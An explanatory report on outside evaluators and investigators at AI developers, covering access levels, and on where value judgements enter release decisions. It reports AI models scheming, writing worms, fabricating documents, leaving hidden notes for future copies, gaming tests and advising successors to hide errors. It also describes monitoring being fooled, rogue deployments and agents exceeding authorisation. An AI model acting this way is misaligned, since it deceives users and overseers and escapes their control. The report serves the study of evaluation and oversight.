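# Outside evaluators and incident investigators at AI developers, and who answers for their judgements

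## Who the outside evaluators and investigators are and what developers use them for

AI developers, the companies that build and release advanced AI models, test their models before release. Most of the larger ones also use outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that assess a developer's models, safeguards or safety practices. An outside evaluator may measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, try to get round the safeguards against such uses, or review the evidence behind the developer's own conclusions. When something goes wrong, other outsiders investigate what happened.

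Almost all of this work is voluntary. Developers choose to give testers access to unreleased models, and a tester who wants to be invited back has to stay on good terms with the developer, as a former evaluator told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Every release also involves deciding whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, is low enough to go ahead. No test can settle this, because it is a normative judgement about what ought to be accepted. How much of that judgement could pass to outsiders depends first on who they are and what developers ask them to do.

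### The parties

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in California. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024) reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in summer 2022, partly because she felt a neutral organisation should be developing tests of AI models. METR mostly studies whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could escape their developer's control. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

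Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service. One of them, EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked it for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws.

Consultancies are newer to the field. Accenture, which advises large companies on technology, works for the developer Anthropic through Faculty, an AI business it bought.

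Governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes can draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

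Forensic firms and law firms come from corporate security and litigation rather than from AI research. A forensic firm uses records to reconstruct what happened in a security incident. Mandiant, which Google owns, is among the best known. A forensic firm often works alongside an incident responder, who contains the damage and restores normal operation, and the same company may do both jobs. Law firms advise on liability and sometimes run inquiries. For instance, OpenAI's board hired WilmerHale to review the events around its brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

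### Five kinds of work

These parties do more varied work than the word "testing" suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, sorts the company's work with outside testers into three forms.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders test a model with their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI arranged such evaluations for GPT-5, released in August 2025, in areas that included long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning in biology and offensive hacking. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes a human. OpenAI gave some testers versions of the model with fewer safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which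 may show signs of deliberate underperformance.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders examine how it ran them. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To test whether a malicious user could bring the model to what OpenAI's safety rules call High capability in biology or hacking, OpenAI did the hostile retraining itself and showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. It said it chose a review because few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated experiments of that scale. The reviewers influenced the work, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the final decision on each recommendation.

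The third form is expert probing. OpenAI gave a panel of biology specialists a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request including harmful ones, and had them try their own scenarios. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. This method draws on working knowledge that a fixed set of questions misses. The specialists' scores went into the overall assessment for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI decided how much help was too much.

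The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Outsiders may *confirm* the developer's assessment by re-running tests, reviewing their design, or checking the reasoning that leads from the results to the safety conclusion. They may add *robustness* by testing the same claims with different methods, or *supplement* the developer's staff with skills and people it lacks. A team asked to confirm adopts the developer's framework, including its definitions of danger, while a team with its own methods is freer to find something the framework leaves out. In either case, the Forum has developers judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and it treats outside assessment as a complement to internal processes rather than a replacement for them.

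An audit is stricter than any of these. An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion, as accountants do with financial accounts. Little outside testing so far would qualify, because the standard is usually missing, though people often call such testing an audit. The Forum acknowledges that frontier capability tests have no technical standards, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. In the meantime, auditors could check a developer against its own published commitments. But Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that no part of OpenAI's most ambitious programme of outside assessment, announced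 in November 2026, would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices.

After an incident, outside investigators use logs, transcripts and interviews to explain what happened and why. They have to work with whatever evidence the incident left. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

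"Embedded" evaluation, the phrase of autumn 2026, is sometimes taken for a sixth kind of work. It really describes where the evaluator sits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. What they do there can be any of the things above, and the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) illustrate the range:

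- Transluce, a nonprofit, will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, which amounts to a methodology review.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test four claims, among them that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.
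- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to debug training runs. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Some of the contracts also provide less than the label suggests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

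### How far developers rely on outsiders

Companies differ considerably in their use of outside testers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, asked them whether independent organisations had tested a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI answered yes for its o3 model and named the testers. Elon Musk's company xAI answered no. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also answered yes, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to identify. It is hard to give this answer much weight, because outsiders can't ask unnamed testers what they did.

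One of the better records for 2026 comes from a tester, Apollo Research. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 sets of tests that developers reported between August 2024 and July 2026 in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The table lists some of these alongside the survey answers and a SecureBio disclosure that NPR described in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

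| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks covered | Time allowed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | Autonomy, scheming, hacking, chemical and biological misuse | Over two weeks for the longest test | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Apollo Research | Deception, scheming, sabotage | No figure | Apollo Research |
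| OpenAI, Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Four business days | NPR |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Alignment (tester declined to give a formal assessment) | No figure | Apollo Research |
| Meta, Muse Spark (May 2026) | Apollo Research | Sabotage, evading oversight, scheming, awareness of being tested | No figure | Apollo Research |
| Zhipu AI, model in the 2025 survey | Unnamed | No details | Over three weeks | Future of Life Institute |
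| xAI, model in the 2025 survey | None | None | None | Future of Life Institute |

The entries are not directly comparable, and no row covers everything a developer did. For example, METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Still, the entries show that readers learn little from being told only that outsiders tested a model. That could mean five organisations working on half a dozen risks, or one team with less than a week.

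The Astra case has the most precise figures. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit, but it got only four. AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Britain's institute gave comparable figures in 2024, with a light, automated check taking one to two weeks from start to report and the deepest tests taking several weeks. Other testers also get little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Axios found that some had seen their time shrink from weeks to days, while they shared one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage caps.

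Apollo Research looked at a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide any formal assessment. Anthropic, which was not obliged to wait, published the system card anyway. This is a fair indication that in early 2026 outside testers supplied evidence when they could, but the developer could go ahead without it.

Developers have also come to rely on outside evaluators to study the companies themselves, as well as the models they release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically,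 regardless of when models are released. As part of this work, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, a weakness that a short pre-launch test would not have found. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, supports this shift, arguing that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, well before the public sees it.

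### The size of the sector

Very few people do this work. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, when CNBC (2026) surveyed the sector. The leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

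Outside evaluators have begun to attract funding, though. METR took in $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. These sums are small compared with the developers' resources, and testing is becoming more expensive. For example, to build its harder benchmark responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where hostile governments also bid. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anybody ran a test.

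Consultancies could increase the scale of outside evaluation. Accenture, which has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. No nonprofit evaluator could match that sum. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, but hardly any of them test AI models. A draft bill in the US Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the government's CAISI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026).

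### From voluntary testing to embedded evaluators

- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government's institute test their models.
- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of an unusual exchange, in which each had run its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI called it the first of its kind.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted terms similar to those of 2024, including access to models with few or no guardrails, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) reported. For xAI, which had commissioned no outside tests of the model in the previous year's survey, this was a change of course. In the same month METR published its report on four developers.
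- 21 July to 11 August 2026: METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. The dates come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in took place that summer too.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026).
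- 29 September 2026: Leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes outside assessment of their safety practices.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI named its four embedded assessors. Safety researchers quickly objected that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
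- Early December 2026: The date set for Transluce's staff to begin six weeks at OpenAI, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027.

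## Where value judgements enter a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation involves both factual questions and value judgements. Whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer. Deciding how much help of that kind a company may sell requires a value judgement. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often settle both in the same document. The table separates them at each step, from choosing what to test to releasing the model.

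| Step | Factual question | Normative question | Who normally settles the normative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | What harm could the model plausibly cause? | Which harms matter enough to test for? | Developer |
| Setting a threshold | How does the danger grow with the model's abilities? | How much danger calls for stronger safeguards, or for stopping? | Developer |
| Deciding how hard to test | How do results change with more time, money and skill? | How much effort is enough? | Evaluator, within limits the developer sets |
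| Judging the evidence | How likely is it that the model has crossed the threshold? | How sure must anyone be before treating it as safe? | Developer, sometimes with outside advice |
| Accepting the residual risk | How much risk remains with safeguards in place? | Is that much tolerable? | Developer's leadership |
| Deciding on release | What would follow from release, and from delay? | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Developer's leadership, in some companies with a board committee |

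### Claude Opus 4, from first tests to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Both models are long out of date, but Anthropic's system card for them covers every step in the table.

Anthropic had chosen the main risks before the evaluation began. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, called for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cybersecurity, and on autonomous action. Other lists are possible, and Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee on safety at OpenAI, said in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that his committee's concerns go well beyond threats to human existence. The choice of risks matters because an outside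 evaluator hired to test for weapons knowledge is unlikely to discover that a model manipulates people.

The policy also set the thresholds. A model able to give serious help with weapons of this kind needed Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which combine tighter security with safeguards aimed mainly at biological misuse. Such a threshold describes what a model can do. It gives no figure for how likely or severe a harm may be, although older fields of safety usually define risk in those terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds have mostly replaced explicit criteria for acceptable risk in advanced AI. For chemicals that damage DNA, by contrast, American regulators accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, as the philosopher Heather Douglas noted in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). People can argue in public about whether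 that risk is too high, but with a capability threshold they first have to work out how much harm the developer was prepared to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

Anthropic then had to decide how hard to test. It evaluated several snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during training, including some with no safety training. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so the company included all their scores in its final report on the model's capabilities. It called this a conservative approach. Counting the best performance of any snapshot makes testers less likely to miss a danger and more likely to raise a false alarm.

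The effort testers put into an evaluation can change its results a great deal. In a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that scores were still climbing at the largest budget. But testers have to stop somewhere, and OpenAI adds that a test of safeguards with too generous a budget can exaggerate the problem. The European Commission's AI Office has held workshops on where to set this limit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which resulted from the workshops, proposes that a suitable evaluation should give a minimum amount of information about the risk, for instance by being sensitive enough to detect meaningful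 changes in performance. These criteria help to rule out poor tests, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

One internal team wrote up the results for Claude Opus 4, and a second criticised the report. Anthropic also consulted outside experts. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided on safeguards. They had not established that the model crossed the threshold for weapons, but they could not rule it out, so they applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. They judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. If Anthropic had required proof of danger before adding safeguards, it would have released Opus 4 with weaker ones on the same evidence.

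The remaining question was how much risk to accept. With the new protections, the model gave harmless answers to 98.76% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's basic tests, and the safeguards blocked every harmful answer when the company re-ran the biology questions. Without those protections, the model wrongly refused 0.07% of harmless requests. A company can usually make a model safer by having it refuse more, but this makes it less useful to legitimate users. The percentages help describe that tradeoff but can't show whether it is a good one.

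Developers can also make a risk look acceptable by measuring only the part they add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines this "marginal risk" as the difference from a chosen baseline, and reports that developers choose different baselines. If the baseline is what rival models can already do, a dangerous model may add very little risk. Every company could truthfully make that argument in turn while the total risk kept rising.

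### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued for more than seventy years about whether scientists can judge evidence without making value judgements. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a test for a lethal ingredient in a drug with a test for defects in a batch of belt buckles. For ethical reasons, we should want far more confidence in the result of the drug test.

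The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". AI evaluators face this risk. Clearing a dangerous model exposes the public to harm, while holding back a safe one delays its benefits and costs the developer money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

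A small calculation shows how much the weighting of these errors can matter. Suppose that missing a real danger costs M, that a needless delay costs D, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it then has an expected cost of p × M, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

p > D / (D + M).

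Suppose two evaluators study the same results and agree that the probability of danger is 5%. The first thinks a missed danger would be 10 times as bad as a needless delay. Her threshold for holding the model back is therefore 1/11, or about 9.1%, so she clears it. The second thinks a missed danger would be 100 times as bad. His threshold is 1/101, or about 1.0%, so he holds the model back. More testing might change their estimate, but at 5% they disagree only about values. At that probability, the decision changes from clearing the model to holding it back when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a delay.

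Much of the loss D falls on the developer and its customers, while the loss M could fall on people who never used the product. A developer that sets the ratio for itself therefore has a reason to set it low, even if everyone involved is honest.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same kind of arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion to Rudner's. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet inoculating a monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, whereas both can use a probability.

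This approach is attractive for outside evaluation. The evaluator would report 5%, and whoever answers for the release would choose the ratio of M to D and defend it. The same report could serve a company considering a public launch and a government agency that wants to use the model on a closed network.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

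Douglas's reply seems better, because it doesn't depend on what "accepting" a hypothesis means. Scientists make choices with foreseeable consequences long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times, for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not readily agree and settled doubtful cases by majority vote.

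A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, while classing them all as cancers will make it look more dangerous. The 1990 review led the state of Maine to relax its regulation. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused liver damage they could recognise under the microscope. Anyone who later calculated a probability of cancer from these counts would have relied on the pathologists' choices, probably without knowing it.

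METR ran into a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On a first count, the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. Whether a model cheated on a particular task is mostly a factual question, but reviewers need a rule for unclear cases, and a strict rule makes the model look less capable. Someone who saw only the 6-hour estimate would not know how much it depended on that rule.

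Other philosophers have taken the reply further. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Katie Steele argues that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policy makers can't avoid value judgements. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright hold that scientific work involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

This doesn't mean that an evaluator should decide whether to release a model, or that values can count as evidence. Douglas says that wanting a result is no reason to believe it, and that values help to decide which errors are more tolerable when the evidence leaves room for error. Jeffrey's division of labour can therefore survive in part. An evaluator can leave the ratio of M to D to someone else, and can publish the larger choices along with the result, as METR's two figures allow. Listing every small choice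 would be much harder, and few boards could redo the analysis with different ones.

A practical obstacle is that evaluators rarely have a probability as precise as 5%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* tries to estimate how much an AI model would help people cause harm, but describes the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Developers who want a usable answer may instead ask for a verdict, which includes a view about which mistake would be worse.

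### When outside advice met a release decision

Apollo Research made a value judgement when it evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally". In giving that advice, Apollo went beyond reporting what it measured and judged that this much deception was unacceptable, even with a low chance of disaster.

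Anthropic published the advice in its system card and agreed with much of the evidence, which largely matched its own. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. The snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, which contains a business's instructions to the model. Anthropic had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning data that included harmful prompts of this kind, though it doubted that this was the only cause. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and that some used obviously invented company names. It still called the increase in deception over its previous model highly concerning.

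Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo had tested, so it would be unfair to say that the company ignored Apollo. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios and concluded that the final model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well have been correct, but repeating Apollo's tests would have provided better evidence, and Anthropic decided that it could do without them. The company made the final decision both on whether it had fixed the problem and on whether to release the model.

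OpenAI says in its 2025 account of its external testing that this work helps inform its deployment decisions, but none of its examples is of a release that outsiders stopped or delayed. The gpt-oss reviewers and the biology specialists mostly affected how hard OpenAI tested and how it interpreted the evidence, and OpenAI made the final decision on each release. Outside findings may have led to fixes that made a delay unnecessary, but the account does not include enough detail to tell.

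### Who decides inside the company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group.

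The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would not say at the time whether it had ever done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had in practice delayed a model many other times, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to the restructuring terms, published this testimony in a critical review.

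These delays are the best evidence that someone besides OpenAI's executives can hold back a model. In those two cases the committee appears to have made the final decision. But the public does not know which models it delayed or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether it applied the right standard. The committee is also only partly independent. In late 2025, all of its four members except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so the extent of the committee's power is unclear.

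OpenAI can also stop a release without outside pressure. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less likely than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult, but did not stay reliably within what users had authorised. Jain called this a trade-off, because a model that gives up too easily is less useful and one that is too persistent may do things that nobody allowed. OpenAI made the final decision about how much of each failing to accept.

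A company can set a threshold without deciding what it will do when a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level, at which a model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It said it would adopt new protections and update the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising measures it should have settled beforehand. A company that sets its limits in advance has less opportunity to adjust them to suit a product it already wants to sell.

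Anthropic has changed its procedure since Claude Opus 4. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company sets out the dangers and its reasons for continuing in risk reports. If those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a report. The reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

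## What outside evaluators are allowed to examine

An outside evaluator can reach reliable conclusions only about things the developer lets it examine. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety claims. METR could use these to measure the model's abilities and read the reasoning behind its actions, but they would not have shown how the model behaved during training. METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers for what went on inside the company.

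### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Poor access can lead an evaluator to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive).

A tester who has only the public version of a model may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Access to helpful-only versions and the chain of thought helps testers tell the two apart. Limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few results to draw any statistical conclusion.

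Snapshots from earlier in training can show when a behaviour began and what might have encouraged it. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who tests only the finished model could easily miss this.

Some tests need access to a model's internal workings. For example, log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer to a question. A tester who asks 20 times and sees only the answers has about a 67% chance of missing the dangerous one (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and might wrongly report that the model can't produce it. A tester with log-probabilities could read off the 2%.

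Other tests use activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) or fine-tuning (further training that can bring out hidden abilities). Access to internals may also help with evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

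Information about the model helps evaluators interpret what they find. Anthropic traced much of the bad behaviour of an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot partly to fine-tuning data it had accidentally left out. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have worked that out, and might have expected the problem to persist in the released version. Developers can also share their test results and the details of their safeguards, which lets evaluators look for gaps in them.

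Apollo gives three reasons for outside evaluators to examine the company as well as the model: testing a model can't show how the company uses it, a model may do serious harm inside the company before release, and the danger often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. To check whether a company monitors every internal use of a model, for example, an evaluator needs documents, system records and conversations with staff. Without them, it has to trust the company's description. Employees can also point out problems that an outsider hadn't thought to look for.

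Time and computing power determine how much of this access an evaluator can use. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outsiders had before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also benefit from keeping access to a model after a newer version replaces it, because otherwise nobody outside the company can repeat the original tests.

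### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which they hope will help companies, evaluators and governments describe their arrangements more clearly.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk to society |
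| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box by this definition, even though it included the chain of thought and a version without the usual restrictions. METR could not, for example, examine the model's activations. The access levels are meant to match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

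A developer has to know roughly how capable and dangerous a model is before it can decide that minimal access is enough, and an outsider might need deeper access to check that decision. A company that underestimates its model could therefore choose a level of access at which nobody is likely to correct the mistake. The taxonomy is also designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it is less useful to an evaluator who wants to study how a company supervises its own models.

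### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have commercial and security reasons to restrict access. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators could do this unintentionally, since many work for several developers and can't forget what they learned from previous ones. A skilled analyst can even use log-probabilities to infer secrets such as a model's size and parts of its design.

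Access can also create some of the dangers that evaluators are trying to prevent. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and criminals could exploit leaked details of how to defeat a company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they acknowledge that protecting against them takes staff time. The company also needs people to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release.

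Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a more systematic way to assess the security risks. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, contains an access and risk matrix. It sets six types of access, which range from sending requests to using model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure, against seven kinds of risk:

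- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator can see
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromised credentials, such as a stolen password
- access that persists when it should have ended

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity rating. A developer can look up the access an evaluator has asked for, see which risks matter most, and choose precautions that address them. This should make it harder to refuse a request by citing "security" in general. For instance, a team that only sends requests to a model has no copy of the model to lose, though someone could still steal the team's password.

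The ratings come from expert judgement rather than a record of past incidents. RUSI consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025 that included staff from AI developers. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models, whose weights the public can't download. It also rates only the risks of granting access, so a developer still has to make a value judgement in weighing those risks against the dangers that an evaluator with less access would miss.

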